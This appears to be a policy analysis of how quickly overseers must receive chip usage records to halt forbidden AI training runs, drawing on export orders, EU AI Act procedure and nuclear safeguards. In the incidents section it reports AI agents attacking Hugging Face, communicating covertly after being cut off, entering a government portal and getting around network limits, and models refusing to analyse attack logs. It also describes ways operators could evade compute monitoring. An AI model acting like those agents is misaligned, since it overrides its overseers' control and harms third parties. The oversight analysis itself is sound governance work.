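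Long runs are also rarely continuous. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, and developers restart from the last saved copy of the weights. In Llama's training, failures roughly every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1%. An overseer must carry its count across interruptions, or it would never see a run reach the threshold.

### How more chips shorten a run

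Doubling the number of chips halves the time needed for the same computation if utilisation stays the same. Utilisation often falls somewhat, because more chips have to exchange results. If doubling a cluster lowers utilisation from 40% to 30%, the run takes two thirds of the original time instead of half. Adding chips still shortens the run, and developers have been adding them quickly.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was equivalent to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. The time the largest site would need to cross a fixed compute threshold therefore halves about every seven months. The operator will not normally use the whole site for one run, because the site may also serve customers or run several jobs. But an overseer that plans for the worst case has to assume that the operator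 could.

Run length need not fall at the same rate, because developers use much of the additional power for larger models. Training compute at the frontier grows by four to five times a year, according to Erben and colleagues, while the largest sites grow by about 3.3 times. Training time would have to grow by 1.2 to 1.5 times a year to make up the difference, close to Epoch's trend of 1.4. So a frontier run may take longer each year but cross a fixed threshold sooner. An overseer that must catch a run before training ends could keep the same reporting interval for years, while one that must catch it before it crosses the threshold would need to keep shortening the interval or raise the threshold.

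Large clusters are also becoming available to more operators. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

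Many operators could shorten a run without buying more chips, because they use most of their research chips for other work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs that produce released models took 9.6% of the research compute budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

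The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the uncertain cost of its Hailuo models, and is about 12% without them. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Even so, a company could finish its final runs much faster by using all its research chips. If final runs take 9.6% of a year's research compute, the whole research fleet could complete them in about 35 days. At MiniMax's 22.6%, it would need about 82 days. Both figures cover a full year's final runs, so a single run would take less time. The chips may be in different data centres with slow connections between them, and some may be too old to be useful. However, an operator breaking a rule has a strong reason to accept this inefficiency, because a shorter run gives the overseer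 less time to react.

A developer might reveal a large training run by clearing other work to make room for it. Usage records would show many experiments stopping at about the same time and one very large job replacing them. This pattern would be a useful early warning, though lawful developers presumably do something similar before an important run.

These fleets have grown since the OpenAI estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Half of the total, about 870,000 H100s, could in theory perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days at 40% utilisation. No single site held that many at the time, so OpenAI would have had to train across several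 data centres.

### Training that continues after pretraining

The run lengths above mostly describe pretraining, or give a single figure without separating the stages. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can add weeks, and the developer can stop and resume it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. While its largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to test its models' behavior and safeguards. An overseer monitoring the chips would have seen training continue, but could not have told from that alone whether the large run had resumed.

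Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final weights, including post-training. Under that rule, a model can finish pretraining below the threshold and cross it during post-training. For example, if the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and pretraining ends at 9 × 10²⁵, another 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning brings the model to the threshold.

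Reinforcement learning adds compute more slowly than pretraining would, because the chips spend much of their time producing the model's attempts at each task, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and use a still lower range in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 12 days to add the last 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2.9 days at 40%. An overseer that knows a model has stopped just short of the limit therefore has a little time before further training could cross it.

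Other forms of post-training are too small for any threshold to catch. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of Tülu 405B's post-training, which taught the model to prefer some answers over others, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could do this in about 20 minutes. The original training took nearly 100,000 times as much computation. Such a stage can still improve particular skills considerably, and Erben and colleagues suggest authorities could require developers to account for it when those skills matter.

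An overseer also has to decide which jobs belong to the same run. Usage records don't contain the weights, so the overseer can't tell from them whether a job in June continues one from April or starts a new model. An operator could exploit this by training in several stages, each below the threshold, with weeks of other work in between. Adding up all the computation on the operator's chips would prevent this, but a large company would then cross the threshold routinely through ordinary work. Even at 20% utilisation, OpenAI's research fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP a week, most of it in separate, lawful experiments.

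The overseer could instead require operators to declare which earlier weights each large job starts from, and check a sample of those declarations against saved copies. It could assume that any undeclared job continues the largest unfinished run on record. It would then count the job's compute from that run's total instead of from zero, so the crossing time may be only a few days on a cluster that would otherwise need a month.

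## Measuring how long an overseer takes to act

If a cluster can cross a threshold in days, the overseer has little time to respond after finding a forbidden run. The action time, A, includes the time the overseer needs to decide to intervene, notify the operator, hear its objections, issue an order and make sure the operator complies. Some overseers can stop a run first and hear the operator's objections afterwards, which can shorten A by weeks.

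Information requests and model tests usually come before the finding, so the time they take belongs to the detection delay, D. An overseer that also counted this time in A would set a shorter reporting interval than necessary.

No government appears to have stopped a training run for exceeding a compute threshold. The best available evidence on A, the time an overseer takes to act, comes from orders about finished models, incidents at AI companies and nuclear diplomacy.

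### The American order of June 2026

The fastest comparable order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards within days of its launch on 9 June. Amazon's chief executive told US officials about it on 11 June. The next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department then required a licence before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

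| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Officials heard of the flaw on 11 June and acted on 12 June | About a day |
| Give notice | The government set Anthropic a deadline | 90 minutes |
| Hear the company | Phone calls on 12 June, a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June | Mostly after the order |
| Issue the order | The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June | Same day as the demand |
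| Carry it out | Both models were offline by 10 pm | Less than five hours |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the letter's arrival time. Herrera and Nolan place the 90-minute deadline before the letter, but The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began with the letter, in which case Anthropic may have finished up to three hours late.

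The government saved most of its time by postponing the discussion. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic objected; it accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

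Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which the department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had long held that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers had already sued to overturn the order. If a judge had suspended it, Anthropic could have reopened access, so an order issued this quickly may not last as long as the overseer needs.

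The letter would also have been a poor way to stop a training run. It kept foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, away from the models, but a company could have kept training with American staff. A federal court could stop a run more directly. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. A judge can decide such a request on the day it arrives, but the government would first need a law that makes the run illegal.

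A government can sometimes get a developer to act by asking, without issuing an order. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. A request can be faster than an order, but an operator hiding a forbidden run is unlikely to agree to one.

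### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as a spokesman stressed in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

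The AI Office normally starts with an information request. The office must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the company of possible fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, contains the time limits for evaluations and fines. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and it sets the deadline case by case. It can also appoint outside experts. Finding them through a public call could take weeks, but the Commission may instead keep a list of candidates or pick members of its scientific panel directly. An overseer that draws up such a list in advance can shorten D considerably.

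Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine can come no sooner than three weeks after the findings. The real time will probably be much longer. The Commission can extend the reply period on request, and the regulation sets no deadline for the final decision. Disputes over trade secrets in the file can also add time, because anyone who objects to a disclosure has a week to do so, and the Commission must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

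This hardly matters if the overseer only wants to punish the operator. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. For this purpose, how long the operator keeps its usage records matters more than how quickly it delivers them.

The Commission can also act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. The regulation sets no minimum time for the company to respond in this case, so the order could come within days, perhaps sooner if officials have prepared for it.

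The regulation names one measure, keeping a model off the market, which would not stop a training run. Its list of measures is open-ended, so the Commission may be able to order a pause in training, but it would have to defend that order without an explicit rule. The AI Act also attaches duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP rather than banning the runs that produce them. For now, the Commission is therefore better equipped to act by a model's release than by the end of its training.

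It is publicly known to have used only the first of these powers so far. The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of models, including monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on their safety incidents.

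The Commission's three months of questions concerned companies' general practices and past incidents, and it had not announced a violation that it needed to stop. That pace would be alarming if a forbidden run were in progress, but an urgent case could move faster. Uuk also describes an open letter to the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU's member states, in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call for full enforcement of the AI Act, including fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check how much compute companies say they use, because the strictest duties currently depend on those statements. Without such checks, the Commission may have no finding to act on, however fast its procedure is.

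### Incidents at AI companies

Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long people take to recognise and stop unwanted AI activity, though none was a breach of a compute rule.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began connecting the events on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day to have some stolen credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

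Ending the attack took two days, and attributing it took nine. For an overseer, the time spent on attribution is part of D. Attributing a training run may be easier, because a usage record comes from a known chip, but it could be similarly hard if an operator had split the run among several cloud companies.

Hugging Face also lost time when two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to a Chinese model that it could run itself. An overseer that plans to search usage records with a commercial AI model should test beforehand whether the model will analyse them.

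OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. On 4 July their activity overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the credentials they had used, deleted the messages they had left for each other and repaired the flaw they had exploited. Four days later the agents found another way to communicate. A therefore continued past 4 July, although OpenAI had good reason to think it had dealt with the problem.

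An operator ordered to stop a training run might pause it and resume it on other chips a few days later, so the overseer needs to keep receiving usage records after the order. With monthly uploads, the overseer might wait up to a month to learn that the operator had disobeyed, unless it sent an inspector or demanded an extra report.

In the second incident, an AI agent reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government found out 84 days later, on 10 September. Nearly all of that time would count towards D, since a government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about. An 84-day delay would use up almost all of a 90-day training run before the overseer started to decide.

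The third incident is closer to a measurement of A. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its network access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering other training of its most capable models. The company controlled the chips and needed no legal notice or hearing, but it still took up to five days to decide on and announce the wider pause. Stopping one run is a smaller decision than stopping most of a company's work, so an overseer may be able to halt a suspicious run well before it decides what to do about the operator's other clusters.

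In all these cases, the companies wanted to end the activity or obeyed when the government told them to, so the cases don't show how long it takes to stop an operator that refuses. To stop one, an overseer might have to go through a cloud company, cut the power or send police, and A should include extra time for this.

### Disputes between states

A foreign overseer usually has to persuade other governments before anything happens, which can take years. On 14 August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited it in February 2003. The agency's board formally found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 24 September 2005, and voted to report it to the UN Security Council on 4 February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006.

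The referral came almost three and a half years after public disclosure. If the board's decision of September 2005 counts as the confirmed finding, the referral came 133 days after the finding and sanctions about 15 months after it. Iran kept enriching uranium after the sanctions, so if A ends only when the forbidden activity stops, it had still not ended.

The delay was partly deliberate, because many governments preferred negotiation to an early referral. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for some of this time. An overseer could also accept a slow dispute over a training run if the operator paused the run during talks. Without a pause, even the 133 days from finding to referral would be longer than a 90-day run.

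The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed a much faster process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives specific deadlines. If Anyone Builds It published it online to accompany a book on the same danger, and its drafters describe many of their numbers as guesses.

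| Step in the draft treaty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
| The accused state explains itself | 5 days |
| The treaty's Executive Council votes on an inspection | No fixed limit |
| The accused state lets inspectors in | 24 hours after the call for an inspection |
| Inspectors finish, and the Council decides whether there was a violation | No fixed limit |
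| States impose sanctions or take other action | No fixed limit |

If the five days run from the complaint and the Council votes at once, inspectors can enter on the sixth day. The Council can also order an inspection without waiting for an explanation if it has credible information. During the 24 hours before entry, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it harder to carry away chips or drives but would not stop someone from sending weights over a network.

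The steps without a time limit could easily take longer than the rest. The accused state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, so the draft has them agree on lists of inspectors in advance. In the online draft, the Council has 15 members, each with one vote, and a majority can approve an inspection. The 2025 paper starts with only the United States and China, which should make the agreement easier to adapt. But if those two members decided by majority, each could block an inspection of itself.

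Even a six-day delay is too long to stop a large cluster from exceeding the draft's limit. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and 16,000 reach it in less than two days. The draft therefore relies on continuous monitoring at declared sites, and requires any state that discovers a run above the limit on its territory to halt and report it. If the monitors cannot establish that chips are not being used for forbidden work, the chips must be switched off.

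In an emergency, the draft lets a state skip sanctions and go straight to sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack. This could make A very short, but only for a state willing to attack another over a training run. If a government would hesitate for weeks, A must include those weeks.

### Chip licences that expire

Under the rule that unverified chips must be switched off, chips stop unless somebody decides that they may continue, which reverses the usual order of events. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a way to build this into the chip, called *offline licensing*. The regulator issues each chip a licence, which is a digitally signed message that the chip can verify and that permits a certain amount of work. The chip counts its work and halts when it has used up the allowance, and the operator needs a new licence to continue.

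Suppose each licence allows a week of work. An overseer that confirms a violation right after a renewal has to wait up to seven days for the chips to stop, but it needs neither an order nor the operator's cooperation. The licence can also run out while the overseer is still checking its evidence, in which case part of the confirmation time doesn't add to the delay. And if the overseer renews licences only after receiving complete usage records, an operator that withholds its records also loses the use of its chips.

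The allowance must be small enough for the rule it enforces. In a week, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the European threshold, so a weekly licence would not stop such a cluster from crossing it. If the chip measures the allowance in operations and the overseer grants a week's worth at the rated speed, a chip at 40% utilisation can run for 17.5 days. Counting the ticks of the chip's internal clock instead, which Petrie assumes every AI chip can do, avoids this. The overseer should also issue licences one at a time, or the operator could build up a reserve.

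Somebody still has to judge whether to renew a licence that expires on a timer. If that decision is late, a lawful run stops, whereas a late decision under an ordinary order lets a forbidden run continue. A three-week hearing like the one in Europe would outlast a weekly licence, so the overseer would have to either keep renewing the licence during the hearing or leave the chips idle.

Leaving 100,000 H100s idle would waste about $15 million a week in chip costs alone. This assumes the chips are used for four years and cost around $3 billion in total, based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. A training run can resume from its last saved weights, but if the chips serve customers, those customers lose the service immediately. A fault in the licensing system could stop many data centres at once.

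The order against Anthropic shows how long a disputed stop can last. Anthropic took the models offline within hours, but the government did not lift the controls until 30 June, 18 days later. Cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, thought the reported technique was one defenders use and called the government's response wildly disproportionate. If she was right, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model for more than two weeks over a minor flaw. An overseer that uses automatic stops would need a quick way to reverse them, or false alarms could soon make the system intolerable.

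A milder version would slow the chips down instead of shutting them down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that, when they expire, either shut a chip down or reduce its capacity. At a tenth of its normal speed, a cluster that would have crossed a threshold in 29 days would need 290. This would give the overseer time to investigate, and a wrongly suspected operator could continue some of its work.

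Petrie aimed for a design that regulators could deploy within a year, ideally by updating the firmware (the chip's built-in software) on chips already sold. The first version would only switch chips on or off, and it depends on the chip refusing any firmware that would ignore the licence. An operator planning a forbidden run would have a strong reason not to install the update, so the overseer would have to check that the operator had installed it.

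In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still treated tamper-resistant on-chip controls as undeveloped. Their proposal relies on inspectors with continuous physical access until those controls exist. A domestic regulator overseeing mostly law-abiding companies might accept firmware licences much earlier, because it could punish tampering.

Between rival states, the harder question is who issues the licences. The operator's own government can renew them for a secret national project, whatever a foreign overseer has found. Requiring the foreign overseer to sign each licence too would let it stop the run by refusing, but it could also shut down every lawful data centre in the country during an unrelated dispute. Few governments would accept that for chips their economy or military depends on.

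## Calculating the longest tolerable reporting delay

If an overseer cannot build a stop into the chips, it has to receive the usage records, find the training run in them and get someone to halt it, all within the available time, W. A rule can set the wait for the next report more freely than the other delays, so it makes sense to estimate the others first and see how much of W they leave for waiting.

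With the detection delay split into its parts (signal, reporting interval, transfer and analysis, confirmation), the requirement D + A < W becomes

s + R + p + c + A < W,

and moving everything except R to the right-hand side gives

R < W − A − s − p − c.

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, no reporting interval is short enough, and even a continuous stream comes too late.

### A worked example

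Suppose a large run leaves a recognisable signal after 2 days, the overseer needs 5 days to transfer and analyse the records and confirm the finding, and stopping the run takes another 14 days. That adds up to 21 days, not counting any delay in reporting. These numbers are assumptions meant to describe a well-prepared domestic regulator. For comparison, the American order against Anthropic took about a day, and a European fine takes at least three weeks.

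The table adds the longest possible wait and compares the total with four values of W. The first two, 2.9 and 29 days, are how long 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation take to reach 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The third, 90 days, is the usual length of the largest known runs, and the fourth, 262 days, is Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest sensible run.

| Delivery of records | Longest wait | Worst-case total | In time for 2.9 days? | 29 days? | 90 days? | 262 days? |
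|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous stream | 0 days | 21 days | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily | 1 day | 22 days | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly | 30 days | 51 days | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly | 91 days | 112 days | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yearly | 365 days | 386 days | No | No | No | No |

By the rearranged formula, the reporting interval must be shorter than 8 days to meet the 29-day deadline, 69 days to meet the 90-day deadline and 241 days to meet the 262-day deadline. Weekly reports would therefore meet the 29-day deadline with a day to spare. For the 2.9-day deadline, the formula gives minus 18 days, so faster reports alone cannot meet it.

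Quarterly reports meet only the last deadline, and meeting it helps little in practice because the operator chooses how long to train. A 90-day run would end three weeks before the overseer could stop it. An overseer should use the 262-day figure only if it has another reason to think shorter forbidden runs are impossible, such as the operator having few chips.

Two reporting schedules can meet the same deadline and still stop a training run at different points. In the worst case, daily reports let the overseer stop a 90-day run on day 22, with about a quarter of the computation done, while monthly reports let it stop the run on day 51, with more than half done. Day 51 is six days too late if the overseer wants to prevent even a half-trained model.

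If risk grows with the size of a training run, faster reporting still helps when it misses the deadline. A run on 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP with either daily or monthly reports, but it would reach about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with daily reports and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with monthly ones.

Each report in which the software misses the run adds another interval to these totals. With monthly reports, one miss raises the total from 51 days to 81, which is still within a 90-day run, but a second would raise it to 111. To allow for *k* misses, the overseer should divide the longest tolerable interval by k + 1. Allowing for one miss therefore lowers the limit for a 90-day run from 69 days to about 34.

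Suppose the software detects 80% of disguised runs from any single report. Two reports would catch 96% of these runs if the misses were independent. The misses are probably not independent, because an operator whose disguise worked in March will use it again in April. More frequent reports therefore protect much better against lost data and random errors than against a disguise that the software cannot recognise.

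### When faster reports gain nothing

A day saved on analysis or action helps the overseer as much as a day saved on reporting. In the example, switching from monthly to daily reports saves more time than all the other delays add up to, so the overseer should probably start there. Switching from daily reports to a stream saves at most one more day, and hiring another analyst may save that day more cheaply.

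The next table varies the action time but keeps the 7 days for the signal, analysis and confirmation. The last row uses the 133 days between the formal finding against Iran and its referral to the UN Security Council.

| Action time | Interval must be shorter than, for W = 29 days | For W = 90 days | For W = 262 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 21 days | 82 days | 254 days |
| 14 days | 8 days | 69 days | 241 days |
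| 30 days | No interval works | 53 days | 225 days |
| 60 days | No interval works | 23 days | 195 days |
| 133 days | No interval works | No interval works | 122 days |

If action takes 30 days, even live reporting would miss the 29-day deadline by eight days. Paying for it would not help stop the run in time, though it might still help the overseer punish the operator or prepare a response. The overseer would do better to obtain the power to order a pause on suspicion.

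For a 90-day run, monthly reports are frequent enough if the overseer can act within 53 days, and daily reports extend that limit to 82 days. An overseer that needs longer will fail with either schedule. A foreign overseer usually acts more slowly than a domestic regulator, so it may need daily reports where the regulator can manage with monthly ones, or may find that even daily reports are not enough.

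The 2.9-day deadline requires a different procedure. Suppose the software recognises a run after one day and takes half a day to search a report, and the cluster halts five hours after an automatic order. That leaves about 1.2 days to wait for the next report, so daily reports would be fast enough, with between four and five hours to spare. But the chips would stop before anyone had confirmed the finding, and a single missed report would make the order too late. The overseer could instead extend the deadline tenfold by raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

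### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar calculation since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants partly to check whether a state has *diverted* material, meaning taken it for possible use in weapons. The state would still need time to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) calls this the *conversion time*, and the agency uses it to determine how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion.

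The IAEA deliberately keeps its estimate of W short. It assumes that the state has already built every workshop it needs, tested the process with substitute materials, and finished the bomb's other parts, and it leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. An AI overseer does something similar when it assumes that the operator has its code, data and chips ready on the first day.

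*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the detection goals from an earlier edition of the glossary. The table lists them beside the conversion times in the 2022 edition. *Unirradiated* material has not been in a reactor, and the isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20% of *highly enriched* uranium.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
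| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same elements in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same elements in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2022 edition still relates the frequency of routine inspections to such timeliness goals, except at facilities with very little material, where the IAEA may inspect at most once a year. Under the earlier edition, inspectors could also use longer goals in a state where they had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. They would then rely partly on the state having no secret workshop where it could use diverted material.

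The earlier edition defined *detection time* as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, which is a limit on D, and added that it should roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available for detection, which is closer to W. An AI agreement that borrows the term should specify which definition it uses, because W also has to cover the time needed to act.

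### Why critics think the nuclear goals are too slow

Cochran, a nuclear arms-control researcher at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, thinks 7 to 10 days is a realistic conversion time for metal. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. A state that can make its parts in ten days could finish them almost three weeks before a one-month deadline. In the formula, a 30-day interval is too long when W is 10 days, even if every other delay is zero.

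Cochran also thinks even the conversion time is too short for diplomacy to work. In his view, IAEA staff could not write their report to the agency's board, and the board could not report to the UN Security Council, before the state had finished the conversion. His worry is understandable, because the IAEA normally sends a state the results of an inspection within 60 days, and even those results are preliminary. The agency may notice a problem much earlier, but a formal finding could easily take longer than the conversion.

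He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a bomb's worth of such material at all. For AI, the corresponding measure would be to limit how many chips an operator may connect without prior approval. With the example's 21 days of other delays and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 138,000 H100s. A larger cluster could cross the threshold before the overseer stopped it, even if the overseer received usage data continuously.

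Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the one-month goal applies to abrupt diversion. If a state removes unirradiated material gradually, detection within a year of the start counts as timely. An AI operator could similarly train a model in stages, each below the threshold. An overseer that looks only for sudden large jobs could meet its deadline for those and still discover the staged run a year late.

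Measurement errors can also make a punctual inspection useless. Kuperman and colleagues describe a reprocessing plant that extracts plutonium from 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With a 1% error in measuring the input, inspectors could be 95% confident of detecting a loss only if it reached 246 kg of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs. Weekly inventories could in theory reveal the sudden loss of a single bomb's worth, but taking an inventory of a large plant takes about a week.

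An advisory group of outside experts recommended that inspectors detect at least 90% to 95% of diversions and keep false alarms below 5%. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not achieve this at such plants and adopted a looser standard that its instruments could meet. Making the alarms more sensitive would also produce more false alarms, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the alarms or even switch the detection system off.

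Cochran reports that the advisory group proposed its detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that inspections were less frequent than the goals called for because resources were limited and member states resisted. AI negotiators should therefore not copy the one-month goal from nuclear practice as if experience had shown it to be enough.

Slow detection goals may still deter violations. A state that finishes its bomb parts before the next inspection may be discovered a few weeks later, and some governments will not want to risk that. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest inspection system against the spread of nuclear weapons has had no known major failure. But Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest arms-control systems, so this record is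 weak evidence that a month is fast enough.

An older version of the system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities because its designers had concentrated on the ones that states declared. Inspecting declared plants more often would not have solved this. For the same reason, a shorter reporting interval does not help an overseer find chips that never report.

### Where the comparison with AI training fails

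The basic method carries over well. The overseer estimates the fastest route to the forbidden result, assumes that the operator has prepared everything, and sets a deadline for each kind of equipment. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the example's 21 days, a cluster of 16,000 H100s would have to report at least every 160 days, and a cluster of 100,000 at least every 8 days. The longer deadlines for small clusters would spare their operators frequent reporting that does little for safety.

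Conversion times for nuclear material change slowly. The estimates the IAEA published in 2022 are the same as those Cochran discussed in 2005. But the time the largest AI data centre needs to reach the threshold halves about every seven months. If a site that needs 29 days today grew at that rate, it would need only 21 days a little over three months from now. The overseer in the example would then be too late even with a stream. A ten-year treaty would need to tie its reporting interval to the number of chips or provide for regular revision.

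Diverted plutonium also leaves a shortage that an inspector may find later. A forbidden training run uses up no chips, so an inspector who counts them a year later will find them all in place. Because the proof is in the logs, an overseer that rarely receives reports must also make sure that the operator cannot alter or delete old logs. But inspectors can count chips exactly, and chips record their own activity, which makes frequent reporting much easier than weekly plutonium inventories.

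A state that diverts nuclear material usually moves it to a place inspectors may not find. A training run continues on the same chips after the overseer detects it, so the overseer knows where to cut the power. The overseer loses this advantage when training ends, because the weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

Baker warned in 2023 that states would probably be less willing to bear the costs of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. He expected this difference to shrink as the risks became more pressing. A schedule that states would accept for plutonium may therefore be politically impossible for data centres, even if it costs less there.

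### A deadline that moves closer during an agreement

Two states that have paused AI development may worry less about a single run than about how long the other would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this time in *Agreements Have a Clock* for a hypothetical case in which a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. Both countries stop trying to make their models more capable but continue safety research and keep acquiring chips.

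If the follower cheats while the leader waits, it advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, adopting methods the leader has already found. Diffusion provides 81% of its progress at first. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and must rely on its own research, which is slow, so it needs 12 months to catch up from six months behind.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the initial gap in capability, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If all three stay constant, the catch-up time is

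T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

The fraction δG/a is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. When it is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, or 12 months for a six-month lead.

Gan requires the detection delay plus the time needed to carry out a response to be shorter than the catch-up time. This is the same as D + A < W, except that the leader responds by restarting its own programme instead of stopping the follower's. The requirement no longer applies near the end of the pause, when the leader is due to restart before the follower could overtake it.

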